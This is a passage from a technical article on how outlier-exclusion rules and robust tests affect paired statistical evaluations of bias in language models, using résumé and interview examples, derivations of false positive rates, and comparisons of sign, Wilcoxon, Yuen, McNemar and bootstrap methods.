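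Random variation in the model's answers is a more serious rival explanation. *BiAxisBias* (2026) reports an instability of 6.3% between identical calls, compared with 10.5% when the wording varied. If the hiring model were about as unstable between identical calls, five changed decisions in 100 would be unremarkable, since some would change even if both versions carried the same name. The direction of the changes is more informative, because random changes should favour men and women about equally often, and all five would favour the same sex only once in 16 times. That is suggestive, but weaker evidence than p = 0.025. Running each of the five pairs again, say twenty times, would settle more than any exclusion rule could, because it would show whether the model keeps rejecting the woman, and so is biased on that résumé, or is merely inconsistent.

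### Four exclusion rules

The usual outlier rules differ in how they define the centre of the data and what counts as a normal distance from it. One uses the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the lower quartile, Q1, and the upper quartile, Q3, which enclose the middle half of the values. Another uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their own median.

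| Rule | Deletes a difference when | Limits in example A with +5.0 | Example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | its distance from the mean exceeds 3s | −3.30 to 4.79 | Deletes all five |
| Interquartile range | it is below Q1 − 1.5 × IQR or above Q3 + 1.5 × IQR | −0.13 to 0.88 | Deletes all five |
| Median absolute deviation | 0.6745 × its distance from the median, divided by the MAD, exceeds 3.5 | −0.12 to 0.92 | MAD is 0, so any non-zero difference is infinitely far away |
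| Grubbs's test | it is the furthest from the mean, and its distance divided by s exceeds a critical value | −2.51 to 3.99 | Deletes one per test, and all five if repeated |

The factor 0.6745 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve.

All four rules delete the +5.0, but the first only just does. Its weakness is that the extreme value helps to set its own limit. When one difference is x and the rest are zero, the mean is x/n and the standard deviation is x/√n, so the distance in standard deviations is

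(x − x/n) / (x/√n) = (n − 1)/√n

Any spread among the other values makes the distance smaller, so this is the maximum for a sample of n. It is 1.79 for five pairs, 2.85 for ten, 3.02 for eleven and 3.18 for twelve. A three-standard-deviation rule therefore cannot delete anything from ten or fewer pairs, however extreme a value is. With eleven pairs, it can delete one only if the differences among the other ten are tiny compared with their distance from it. If a paper reports applying this rule to eight pairs, the rule cannot have removed any of them.

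Grubbs's test avoids this problem by adjusting the limit to the sample size. According to NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute, the critical value is

((n − 1)/√n) × √(t² / (n − 2 + t²))

where t is the threshold of a t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom at a significance level of α/(2n). The first factor is the maximum distance derived above, and the second is always below 1, so an extreme enough value can exceed the limit even in a tiny sample. At α = 0.05 the critical value is 2.29 for ten pairs, 2.41 for twelve and 3.38 for 100. NIST's example has eight measurements, seven of them between 199 and 203 and one of 245.57. The last is 2.47 standard deviations from the mean, so Grubbs's test identifies it as an outlier and a three-standard-deviation rule would keep it. The test assumes that the other values roughly follow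 a bell curve, which makes it unsuitable for a column of zeros and ones.

Rules based on quartiles and medians are more reliable because a few extreme values hardly move a quartile or a median. In example A, the interquartile limits would be the same whether the twelfth difference were 5 or 5,000. Leys, Ley and Klein (2013), in *Detecting outliers*, recommend the MAD over the standard deviation for this purpose. However, Iglewicz and Hoaglin report that the interquartile rule also marks values in clean data, with at least one marked in 23% of samples of 20 from a bell curve and in 52% of samples of 100. They use the rule to identify values to examine, and warn against declaring values defective on that basis alone.

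For yes/no decisions, the supposedly better interquartile and MAD rules do worse than the three-standard-deviation rule. If the model favours the man in ten of 100 pairs and treats the rest equally, the three-standard-deviation rule keeps all ten, but the other two rules delete them because both quartiles and the MAD are zero. The interquartile rule deletes every changed decision when there are up to 24, and the MAD rule when there are up to 49. Under the MAD rule, a model could therefore reject 49 of 100 women because of their names and still have a measured bias of zero.

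### How extreme pairs hide each other

One extreme value can also keep another from being deleted, which statisticians call masking. Suppose example A gains a thirteenth résumé whose difference is also +5.0. The standard deviation rises to 1.75, and each extreme pair is now only 2.25 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule that deleted one such pair before now keeps both.

Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, came across this limit while looking for failing disk drives in groups of 14. No drive ever scored more than 3.474 standard deviations above its group, in data from 600,000 drives, and the team that supplied the data had put this down to physical constraints. The cut-off was (14 − 1)/√14. They proved that with k equally extreme values among n, the largest possible distance is

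√((n − 1)(n − k) / (nk))

The rule can delete two equal outliers only if the sample has at least 21 pairs, and five only if it has at least 51. With 100 pairs of yes/no decisions, the formula puts nine changes in the same direction 3.16 standard deviations from the mean, and ten changes 2.98. Under the three-standard-deviation rule, the result is therefore no bias if nine women lose an interview, but a bias of 10 percentage points (t = 3.3) if ten do.

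Masking also affects the check of deleting one pair at a time to see whether the result stays significant. With both +5.0 résumés in the sample, t is 2.20 and p is 0.048. Deleting one raises the p-value to 0.08, which suggests the bias depends on a single résumé. Deleting both lowers the p-value to 0.000015. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) identifies masking as an obstacle to finding the set of observations whose removal would change a conclusion most.

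The generalised extreme studentised deviate test was designed to detect several outliers. According to NIST, the researcher sets a maximum number of outliers, then repeatedly removes the value farthest from the mean and recalculates the mean and standard deviation until that many values are gone. Each removed value's distance from the mean, in standard deviations, has its own critical value, and the last distance to exceed its critical value determines the number of outliers. For the thirteen résumés, the first distance is 2.25, below its critical value of 2.46, but the second is 3.16, above its critical value of 2.41, so the test marks both values as outliers. The MAD rule also finds both, without repetition.

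Even with better outlier detection, researchers still have to decide what to do with a detected pair. Derrick and colleagues could not find a suitable detection method for their small paired samples.

### What the rule measures distance from

The outliers a rule identifies depend on whether it is applied to the score of each text, to the paired differences, or to one group at a time. Many reports mention "outliers beyond three standard deviations" without specifying which of these they used.

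An outlier rule applied to single texts, like the one in RedditBias, could miss the extreme résumé in example A. If ratings have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, the rule keeps a man's rating of 7 and a woman's rating of 2, even though their difference of 5 is much larger than all the others. An outlier rule for a paired t-test has to be applied to the differences within pairs.

Applying the rule to differences pooled across groups can delete all the evidence of discrimination against one group. Suppose that the 100 applicants in example B come from 20 nationalities, with five pairs for each, and that every pair compares a foreign name with a local one. Suppose also that the five changed decisions all concern the same nationality. Across the whole sample, these five differences are outliers, so the rule deletes them. Within that nationality, all five differences equal 1, so none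 is an outlier, and the model has rejected every applicant from it.

André (2022), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, argues against setting outlier limits separately for the conditions being compared, such as each group's scores, because doing so produces too many false positives. A reply, *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, defends separate limits when a common limit would remove values selectively from one condition. This could happen when group terms have very different perplexities.

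Using one limit for both groups also biases the comparison when the groups really differ. It mostly removes low values from the lower group and high values from the higher one, which pulls the two means together. Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, simulated two independent groups whose means were 0.8 standard deviations apart. With normally distributed data, 250 observations and a limit of two standard deviations, the estimated difference was 18% too small on average, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 56% of the time.

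Karch's data with a long right tail more closely resemble perplexity scores. With 50 observations and a MAD rule, deleting outliers made the estimated difference 11% too small but raised the share of significant results from 55% to 95%, because removing the largest values shrank the standard error by more than it shrank the difference. Bias evaluations that delete high-perplexity texts and then run an independent t-test follow much the same steps, so they may understate the size of a bias and overstate the precision of their estimate.

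## How exclusion rules change the false positive rate

Outlier deletion can produce a significant difference even when the model treats both groups alike and every score is correct. Researchers usually calculate the exclusion limits from the same sample they then test. If the sample mean is too high by chance, the limits are too high as well, and deletion raises the mean of the remaining pairs further. The t-test assumes that nobody selected those pairs, so its standard error doesn't include this extra variation.

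### The rate after a cut at two or three standard deviations

Suppose that n independent paired differences, where n is large, follow a normal distribution with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a rule deletes every difference more than c standard deviations from the sample mean.

Suppose first that the limits stay fixed at −c and c. Let p be the proportion of the bell curve between them and φ(c) the height of the curve at c. The retained differences have variance v/p, where v = p − 2cφ(c). There are about np of them, so the squared standard error of their mean is v/(np²). This is correct when the limits are fixed, so a 5% test keeps its 5% false positive rate.

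In practice the limits follow the sample mean, m. If m is slightly above 0, the upper limit rises by m, and a proportion φ(c)m of the pairs, with differences of about c, escapes deletion. The lower limit rises by m as well, so the rule deletes an equal proportion with differences of about −c. Both changes raise the total. Writing k for 2cφ(c), the mean of the retained pairs is approximately

(a + km) / p

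where a is the sum of the differences between the fixed limits, divided by n. Across repeated samples a has a variance of v/n, m has a variance of 1/n, and their covariance is v/n, because samples with a high m usually have a high a. The retained mean therefore has a variance of (v + 2kv + k²)/(np²). Dividing this by the squared standard error gives

true variance / computed variance = 1 + 2k + k²/v

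The sample standard deviation varies too, but it moves the two limits in opposite directions and the effects cancel.

| Cut (c) | Pairs deleted | k | v | True / computed variance | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.216 | 0.739 | 1.495 | 10.9% |
| 2.5 | 1.2% | 0.088 | 0.900 | 1.184 | 7.2% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.027 | 0.971 | 1.054 | 5.6% |

For c = 2, the t-statistic's standard deviation is √1.495 = 1.22 times what it should be. The threshold of 1.96 then works like a threshold of 1.60, which a standard normal statistic exceeds in absolute value 10.9% of the time.

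With 100 pairs, the mean of all the differences has a standard deviation of 0.100. Removing differences more than two standard deviations from the mean raises the mean's standard deviation to 0.110 but lowers the computed standard error to 0.090. A nominal 95% confidence interval then contains the true mean 89% of the time.

If the data are normally distributed, a cutoff of three standard deviations has little effect on the false positive rate because it removes only about one pair in 370, and it cannot remove any from a sample of ten or fewer. But perplexities and yes/no decisions are far from normally distributed.

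### Genuine scores with a long tail

In *Outlier removal, sum scores, and the inflation of the type I error*, Bakker and Wicherts (2014) simulated independent t-tests on the kind of scores that psychological tests and questionnaires produce. On a short and difficult test, most people get few questions right and a small number get many, so the scores have a long right tail. Deleting scores more than two standard deviations from the mean raised the false positive rate above 20%.

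A long tail makes the problem worse because the high scores raise both the mean and the standard deviation. A sample that happens to contain more high scores has a higher limit and keeps more of them. With whole-number scores, a small shift in the limit can also add or remove everyone with a particular score. Models that rate résumés in whole points produce the same kind of data.

In *Doubts on the efficacy of outliers correction methods*, Fonnesu and Kuczewski (2019) used simulations to test six methods: cuts at two and three standard deviations, the MAD and interquartile rules, Grubbs's test, and winsorizing, which pulls extreme values inwards instead of deleting them. They drew pairs of samples from a single population, so every significant difference was a false positive and every outlier was a genuine value. For each method, they kept 10,000 pairs in which the method found at least one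 outlier.

All six methods raised the false positive rate of the t-test. With bell-curve data, the increase was largest in small samples, and for the three-standard-deviation rule and Grubbs's test it disappeared in samples of about 500 or more observations. This is compatible with the 5.6% derived above, because 10,000 trials are barely enough to distinguish 5.6% from 5%. Perplexities are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. With log-normal data, the false positive rate increased with sample size.

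These rates cover only samples in which a method found something to remove. Bakker and Wicherts averaged over all samples, including those in which the rule found nothing, and Fonnesu and Kuczewski say this is probably why their own rates were somewhat higher. The higher rates are more relevant to a researcher who has found an outlier and is deciding whether to delete it.

### Simulations with planted errors

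Researchers delete outliers because some are errors, so a fair test of exclusion rules has to include errors. In a second set of simulations, Fonnesu and Kuczewski replaced up to seven of the 20 values in one sample with values four to eight standard deviations from the mean. This contamination raised the false positive rate by itself because it affected only one of the two groups.

With bell-curve data, the MAD, interquartile and two-standard-deviation rules reduced the excess false positives, but only when the sample contained more than two planted values. With log-normal data, deletion produced even more false positives. The rules often kept the planted values, which looked like part of the long tail, and removed genuine high values from the clean sample. The three rules that worked best against contamination also produced the most false positives when there was none.

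Berger and Kiefer (2021) reached a conclusion more favourable to deletion in *Comparison of Different Response Time Outlier Exclusion Methods*. They simulated 505,000 pairs of samples, each with 20 to 100 response times per condition and a true difference between 0 and 100 milliseconds. They replaced up to 10% of the times with outliers that represented guesses and lapses of attention. These outliers either lay beyond all the valid times or partly overlapped with them. They then applied ten methods, including deleting nothing, and ran independent t-tests.

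They defined bias as the proportion of significant tests after a method minus the proportion in the same samples before contamination. These are some of the averages over both kinds of outlier:

| Method | Change in significant tests (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No exclusion | −21.2 |
| Three standard deviations | −4.9 |
| Two standard deviations | +3.1 |
| Interquartile range | +11.0 |
| Median absolute deviation | +15.6 |
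| Median absolute deviation, adjusted for skew | +20.2 |

When there was no true difference, keeping all the data did not raise the false positive rate, whereas the MAD and interquartile rules did. Keeping all the data still gave the largest average bias, −21.2, because the test missed real differences, and Berger and Kiefer recommend rules based on standard deviations. The averages combine false positives and missed differences, since they cover every true difference from 0 to 100 milliseconds.

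The two-standard-deviation rule did better here than in the derivation because the planted outliers enlarged the standard deviation. This moved the limits further out, and much of what the rule removed was contamination. When the outliers overlapped with the valid times, they enlarged the standard deviation less, and the rule's bias rose to +6.2 points.

How relevant this result is to bias evaluations depends on where the extreme pairs come from. The planted outliers were all unrelated to the difference under study, so removing them could only help. A parser that reads "6 out of 10" as 10 produces similar errors. But if a model rejects five women because of their names, excluding those values removes the effect being studied.

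### Limits that ignore the groups

André argues that exclusion rules raise the false positive rate when they depend on the hypothesis under test. His survey of papers in a leading psychology journal found that researchers commonly set limits separately for each experimental condition. Each set of limits then follows its own group's mean, as in the derivation, and exaggerates any chance gap between the groups. In his simulations and a re-analysis of existing data, the false positive rate reached 43%. He proposes computing one set of limits from all the data, regardless of group. The test then keeps its nominal false positive rate if the groups really are alike.

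Karch replies that such a rule assumes the groups are alike and distorts the results whenever they are not. In one of his simulations, with log-normal data and a MAD rule, the estimated difference was 16% too small whatever the sample size. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 86% of the time with 50 observations and never with 10,000, because larger samples gave narrower intervals around the same wrong number. In another case, where the group with the lower mean had four times the variance of the other, deletion made a small true difference look almost three times as large.

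Paired differences form a single column of numbers, and the null hypothesis is that their mean is zero. Limits centred on the sample mean therefore correspond to separate limits for each group, and André's objection applies to them. A rule blind to the hypothesis would centre its limits on zero and exclude differences by their absolute size. In the derivation, this removes the term km and returns the false positive rate to 5%.

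Karch's objection then applies to the zero-centred rule. If the differences are normally distributed with a true mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, deleting everything beyond −2 and 2 removes far more high values than low ones. The remaining pairs have a mean difference of 0.38, which is 24% too small. Limits centred on the sample mean would leave the estimate at 0.5 but make the intervals too narrow, so neither rule gives both a valid test and a valid estimate.

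Both versions also need the differences to be symmetric around their mean. Suppose a model scores the man's version 0.2 points higher in 95% of pairs and 3.8 points lower in the other 5%, so the average difference is zero. The rare large differences lie more than four standard deviations out, so a three-standard-deviation rule deletes them, wherever it centres its limits, and leaves an average of 0.2 in favour of men. With enough pairs, this difference will be statistically significant almost every time. If the comparison were between two independent groups with the same skewed distribution, much of the distortion would cancel because each group would lose a similar tail, but a paired test has only one set of differences, so the distortion remains.

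For a rule that removes texts based on their own scores, as in RedditBias, the effect on the false positive rate depends on whether the limits are set for each version separately or for both together. André's objection applies to separate limits, but less strongly when the test is paired. The two versions of a phrase usually have similar scores, so deletion depends mainly on how predictable the phrase is and only slightly on the difference between the versions. If the scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9 between versions, the same kind of large-sample calculation gives a false positive rate of 5.7% after a cut at two standard deviations, compared with 10.9% for a cut on the differences.

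Using the same limits for both versions avoids that problem if the versions have the same distribution. Karch shows that it can still produce many false positives when their means are equal but their spreads differ. He simulated log-normal data in which one group had four times the variance of the other, and deleted values more than three standard deviations from the common mean. With 250 observations, 61% of the tests were false positives. Without deletion, the rate in his simulations was never above 7%. Only high values exceeded the limit, and most of them came from the more variable group, so deletion lowered that group's mean more. With normally distributed data, the false positive rate rose only slightly.

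Pairing does not prevent this. If ten phrases all have a perplexity of 100 in one version, while in the other version nine have 90 and one has 190, both means are 100. The standard deviation across all 20 texts is 21.8, so the 190 lies 4.1 standard deviations above the mean and the rule drops its pair. The second version has the lower perplexity in all nine remaining pairs. A group term that is unremarkable in most phrases but very surprising in a few could produce this pattern in a real benchmark.

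*The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination* defends separate limits for cases in which common limits would make selection bias worse. André's simulations left out those cases, and the commentary's own simulations support separate limits in them. A researcher choosing between common and separate limits therefore needs to know how the extreme values arose, and cannot learn this from the scores alone. Karch concludes that nobody should delete a value merely because it is an outlier, whichever limits identified it.

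### Choosing a rule after seeing the result

The rates so far hold if the researcher applies the same rule regardless of the outcome. In response-time research, Vankov (2023) found that studies of the same phenomenon used different outlier treatments and argues that the choice is often arbitrary, which makes selective reporting possible. Researchers evaluating bias have the same freedom, and they can also choose whether to apply the rule to texts or to differences.

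Deleting very little data can raise the false positive rate if the deletion favors the apparent bias. If 100 paired differences are normally distributed with a true mean of zero, deleting only the pair that most contradicts the apparent bias raises the rate from 5% to between 9% and 10%. *Effect of removing outliers on statistical inference* simulated two samples from one population and removed the highest value from one and the lowest from the other. The effect on the false positive rate remained measurable with sample sizes in the thousands.

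Choosing between two fixed analyses can raise the false positive rate less. In their testosterone study, Pollet and van der Meij also counted how often at least one of the two tests, with and without the outliers, was significant. When they compared two arbitrary groups, each test alone gave about 5% false positives. This fits André's argument, because the outlier limits appear to have come from the whole sample. Reporting whichever test was significant raised the rate to between 5.2% and 6.9%. In the design that measured each participant twice, the rate was 6.3% to 7.6%, but single tests in that design gave up to 6.9%.

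The increase is larger when one of the options is already a faulty test. For a large set of normally distributed differences, choosing between the full data and a cut at two standard deviations gives a false positive rate of about 12%, mostly because of the cut. Bakker and Wicherts found that the rate was particularly inflated when researchers could change the threshold after seeing how it affected the result. When Fonnesu and Kuczewski simulated a search for significance across seven correction methods, the false positive rate came close to 50% in large log-normal samples. Part of that comes from the methods themselves, since several perform badly on such data even without a search.

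The problem remains when researchers replace the p-value with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. *Truncating the Likelihood Allows Outlier Exclusion Without Overestimating the Evidence* shows that deleting outliers can inflate the Bayes factor too, and proposes building the cut-offs into the statistical model so that the calculation accounts for the deleted values.

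Pollet and van der Meij advise researchers to set the exclusion criterion in advance, report results both with and without the outliers, and be cautious if the two sets of results differ strongly. They also suggest keeping every value that is not a measurement error and using methods that are less sensitive to extreme values. They recommend identifying outliers with medians or quartiles, but this looks less safe after the later simulations, in which those rules produced some of the highest false positive rates. Barikeri and colleagues cite the study for their deletion rule but did not follow its main recommendation.

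## Tests that keep the extreme pairs

Researchers can keep an extreme pair and use a test that limits its influence, so they don't have to decide whether the pair is an error. But most of these tests assess whether the typical difference is zero rather than whether the average difference is zero, and the two answers can differ for the same model.

The table applies several of these tests to the two running examples. Example A has eleven résumés whose differences slightly favour the man's name, plus a twelfth with a difference of +5.0 or −4.0. Example B has 100 applicants, five of whom got an interview only under the man's name. The entries are two-sided p-values, except in the bootstrap row.

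| Test | A with +5.0 | A with −4.0 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.025 |
| Sign test | 0.0005 | 0.006 | 0.0625 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 0.0625 |
| Sign-flip permutation test of the mean | 0.0005 | 1.0 | 0.0625 |
| Yuen's test, 20% trimmed mean | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | Undefined |
| McNemar's exact test | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.0625 |
| Bootstrap 95% interval for the mean | 0.29 to 1.55 | −0.77 to 0.42 | 0.01 to 0.10 |

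### Treating the signs as coin flips

If the name on a résumé had no effect on the model, a paired difference of 0.4 would be as likely as one of −0.4. The sign of each difference would then be like a coin flip, which is the basis of the sign test, the signed-rank test and the permutation test.

The sign test checks whether positive and negative differences are equally common. It drops any zeros and counts how many of the remaining differences are positive, ignoring their size. In example A with the +5.0 included, all twelve differences are positive. If both signs were equally likely, the chance of all twelve having the same sign would be 2/2¹² ≈ 0.0005. Because an advantage of 0.1 counts as much as one of 5.0, the test wastes information when the sizes are reliable.

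The Wilcoxon signed-rank test drops zeros, ranks the remaining differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. It compares this sum with the sums from all possible combinations of signs. The +5.0 gets rank 12, as it would if it were 0.7. With all the signs positive, the p-value is again 0.0005. If the twelfth difference is −4.0, the positive ranks add up to 66 out of 78, and about 3% of the sign combinations split the ranks at least as unevenly.

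The signed-rank test, which textbooks often describe as a test of the median, is one only if the differences are symmetric around their median. If they are asymmetric, the test can reject the null hypothesis even when the median is zero.

The sign-flip permutation test keeps the actual size of each difference. In example A, it calculates the mean for all 4,096 combinations of signs, and the p-value is the proportion of those means at least as far from zero as the observed one. For larger samples, a program usually draws several thousand combinations at random. With the extreme pair at +5.0, the p-value is 0.0005, although the t-test gives 0.08 for the same mean. The extreme pair inflates the t-test's standard error, but its size is the same in every combination of the permutation test, so the result depends on the signs of the other eleven. With the extreme pair at −4.0, the observed mean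 of −0.01 is as close to zero as any combination can get, and the p-value is 1.

All three tests can mislead a researcher who wants to know the average difference. The model described earlier scores the man's version 0.2 points higher in 95% of pairs and 3.8 points lower in the other 5%, so its average difference is zero. A sample of twelve pairs has a 54% chance of containing none of these rare pairs. In that case, all twelve differences are 0.2 and all three tests give p = 0.0005. Rejecting the coin-flip hypothesis is correct, because the model does treat the names differently, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model favours men on average.

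Derrick and colleagues, whose simulations showed how one extreme pair weakens the t-test, ran the signed-rank test and Yuen's test on the same data. Neither lost power as an extreme difference grew in the direction of the true effect. Without an extreme pair, both had slightly less power than the t-test. In samples of 25, the signed-rank test detected the true difference 65% of the time, Yuen's test 61%, and the t-test 67%.

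### What five pairs can show

Under the null hypothesis, five nonzero differences have 32 equally likely combinations of signs, including one that is all positive and one that is all negative. None of the three sign-based tests can therefore give a two-sided p-value below 2/32 = 0.0625 with five differences. Six differences can give 0.031, and a p-value below 0.01 requires at least eight.

The audit of ClinicalBERT mentioned at the start reported p = 0.033 for what appear to be five paired differences. None of these tests could have produced a significant result from those differences. The t-test gives a lower p-value because it assumes that the differences come from a normal distribution, which nobody can check with five values.

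Derrick and colleagues' example of six pairs has the same limit, because one of its differences is zero. The signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.0625 whether the sixth difference is 7 or 37, so it is more stable than the t-test, but its result could never have been significant.

Some programs can hide this limit because they replace the exact calculation with a bell-curve approximation when several differences are the same size. In example B, where all five nonzero differences equal 1, the approximation gives a p-value of 0.025, or 0.037 with a continuity correction, instead of 0.0625. Two researchers could therefore run a signed-rank test on the same data and disagree about whether the bias is significant. Reports should state whether the p-value is exact and how the test handled ties and zeros.

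### Trimming without pretending the data were never there

A 20% trimmed mean leaves out the lowest and highest fifths of the differences and averages the rest. With twelve pairs, it leaves out the two lowest and the two highest, because the calculation rounds down to whole pairs. In example A with the +5.0, the remaining eight differences average 0.375.

Yuen's test asks whether the trimmed mean of the whole population is zero. Its standard error does not come from the eight remaining values alone. The test first winsorizes the sample, replacing the two lowest differences with the third lowest (0.2) and the two highest with the third highest (0.5). The squared deviations of these twelve values from their own mean add up to 0.1667. With h = 8 values left after trimming, the test statistic is

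t = trimmed mean / √(0.1667 / (h(h − 1))) = 0.375 / √(0.1667/56) = 6.9

with h − 1 = 7 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.0002. The formula that Derrick and colleagues give produces 6.3, mainly because it uses the nominal 20% rather than the two whole pairs actually cut from each end. The conclusion is the same either way.

Deleting the same four pairs and running an ordinary t-test on the other eight would give t = 10.2. Sladekova and Field (2025), in *Robust statistical methods and the credibility movement of psychological science*, explain that this is wrong because trimming requires sorting the sample, so the remaining values are no longer independent of one another and the ordinary standard error is inaccurate. They point out that deleting outliers by hand creates the same problem. Yuen's test corrects for the trimming, and because it always cuts the same share from both ends, nobody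 has to judge individual pairs.

The test can still fail completely. In example B, trimming 20 pairs from each end removes all five changed decisions. The trimmed mean and the winsorized variance are then both zero, so the test statistic is 0/0, which is undefined. The same happens in any yes/no evaluation where the model changes its decision in fewer than a fifth of the pairs, always in the same direction. Like the exclusion rules, trimming then discards the cases in which the model discriminated.

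### McNemar's test for yes/no decisions

McNemar's test is the standard choice for yes/no outcomes. It compares b, the number of pairs in which only the man got a yes, with c, the number in which only the woman did. The null hypothesis is that these two kinds of pair are equally likely. The exact version calculates the probability that b + c fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as the observed pairs. For b = 5 and c = 0, that probability is 2/32 = 0.0625.

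In paired binary data, all nonzero differences have the same size, so the exact sign, signed-rank and permutation tests all reduce to McNemar's exact test. Getting the same result from several of them therefore provides no additional evidence.

McNemar's test uses only the changed decisions. Five changes in the same direction give p = 0.0625 whether the model judged 100 applicants or 10,000. A report should therefore also give the mean difference, which is 5 percentage points for 100 applicants and 0.05 percentage points for 10,000.

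The exact version is also overcautious. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated false positive rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and an intended rate of 5%. They compared several versions, including these:

| Version of McNemar's test | Average false positive rate | Highest rate | p-value in example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.0625 |
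| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 0.031 |
| Large-sample | 4.3% | 5.4% | 0.025 |

The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value, which gives 0.0625 − 0.03125 ≈ 0.031 in example B. The large-sample version divides b − c by √(b + c) and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. In example B the result is 2.24, with a p-value of 0.025. This is almost the same as the t-test's p-value, so the t-test is less misleading here than it appears when compared with the exact tests.

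Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version and advise against ever reporting the exact one. Their advice seems sound for routine use, but the mid-p version's false positive rate stays below 5% only on average across different numbers of changed decisions. If an unbiased model changes five decisions, all five will go the same way 6.25% of the time, and the mid-p version will call every such result significant. Other numbers of changes produce fewer false positives, which brings the average down. Example B is borderline, so a researcher who picks the version after seeing the data can make it significant or not.

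### Bootstrap intervals and their limits

The bootstrap draws new samples from the data to estimate how much the mean would vary. A program picks twelve differences from the twelve in example A, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It records the mean, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and uses the range of the middle 95% of the means as a confidence interval. The method still measures the mean, but it doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve.

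With the +5.0 included, the bootstrap interval runs from about 0.29 to 1.55, whereas the t-test's interval runs from −0.11 to 1.60 and includes zero. The bootstrap result looks more certain than it is, partly because all twelve differences are positive, so no resample can have a mean of zero or less. Even two pairs that both favoured the man would give an interval above zero, although two pairs would agree in direction half the time by chance. The upper end depends mostly on how often a resample draws the extreme pair, which is absent from 35% of the resamples and appears three or more times in about 7%.

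*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) warns that bootstrapping does not overcome the weakness of a small sample and may work poorly when the statistic depends on a few observations. Bootstrap intervals also tend to be too narrow in small samples, because the bootstrap's standard error is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n) and the simple interval ignores uncertainty about the spread. For five differences drawn from a normal distribution, the interval is roughly a third shorter than the t-test's. Drawing more resamples makes the interval more repeatable but not wider.

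The same problem arises with yes/no decisions. If only four of the 100 applicants in example B had lost an interview, the bootstrap interval would still exclude zero, while McNemar's exact test would give p = 0.125 and the mid-p version 0.0625.

Bowyer and colleagues, who advise against large-sample formulas for small evaluations, simulated pairs of yes/no results for two models answering the same 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. In small samples, the bootstrap intervals, like the large-sample intervals, contained the true difference less often than they should have. The calculation is the same when one model answers two versions of each text. In a bias evaluation, though, the answers to the two versions probably agree much more often than the two models' answers did in these simulations, so 100 pairs may contain only a handful of informative ones.

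Both kinds of interval can also shrink to a single point. On a real benchmark of 20 questions, Bowyer and colleagues show error bars of zero width for models that got every question right or every question wrong. In a bias evaluation, the interval runs from 0 to 0 when a model never changes its decision. This doesn't prove that there is no bias, because a model that changes its decision in 5% of pairs will still show no changes in 36% of samples of 20 pairs.

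They recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. In the paired simulations, only the Bayesian intervals contained the true value at close to the stated rate when samples were small. These simulations favored the paired Bayesian method because they drew the true values from the prior it assumed. In further simulations with mismatched priors, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the large-sample ones.

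A simpler Bayesian calculation works for example B. It assumes that, before seeing the data, the share of changed decisions that favour men is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. All five changed decisions favoured men, so the probability that this share is above one half is 63/64, or 98%. Unlike a p-value, this is a probability about the model itself. It depends on the prior, so someone who expected most models to be nearly even-handed would get a lower figure.

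### Average harm or the typical pair

The tests disagree most about example A with the −4.0 included. The trimmed-mean test gives strong evidence that the model favours the man, while the t-test and permutation test give none. Both results are correct because the tests evaluate different hypotheses.

| | Mean | Median | 20% trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with +5.0 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| A with −4.0 | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
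| B | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

A mean counts rare large harms in proportion to their size, while a median or trimmed mean describes the typical pair and hardly changes if a few pairs become much worse. In example B, the typical applicant suffers no discrimination, yet five women in a hundred lose an interview. Anyone deciding whether to use this model for hiring needs the mean because it includes those lost interviews.

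Research in other fields often aims to describe the typical case. *Medical education research*, an introduction to robust methods, uses the data 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6, 7, 25 and 43. It favors the 20% trimmed mean of 5.1 over the mean of 10 because the trimmed mean reflects the typical response. That is reasonable if 25 and 43 are oddities. But if the numbers measured harm to eleven applicants, the two applicants with those values would have suffered 62% of the total.

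Testing the typical pair is better when the extreme pairs are weak evidence about bias. This is common in perplexity benchmarks, where a rare group term can produce a large difference even on a log scale. A researcher who wants to know whether a model generally prefers stereotypical sentences has little reason to let a few unusual phrases determine the result.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based ANOVA for Trimmed Means* points out that different trimming strategies test different hypotheses, and recommends choosing one based on the subject matter. A 5% trimmed mean and a 20% trimmed mean are different quantities, and switching between them after seeing the p-values is another form of selective reporting.

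Sladekova and Field suggest planning both an ordinary and a robust analysis in advance and publishing both. If the estimates diverge, the distribution is probably lopsided or contains outliers. In a bias evaluation, if the mean is well above the trimmed mean, as in example A with the +5.0, a few pairs add a large bias to a small general one. If the mean is near zero but the trimmed mean is positive, a rare large advantage for one group offsets a common small advantage for the other. Comparing the estimates is safer than comparing the p-values, which can also disagree because one test has less power.

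Sladekova and Field pass on the advice to interpret the robust estimate when it differs from the non-robust one. Following this advice when measuring bias in decisions about people could hide the harm. They also warn that robust estimators are unsuitable for predictions about individuals in the tails.

### Two evaluations from 2026

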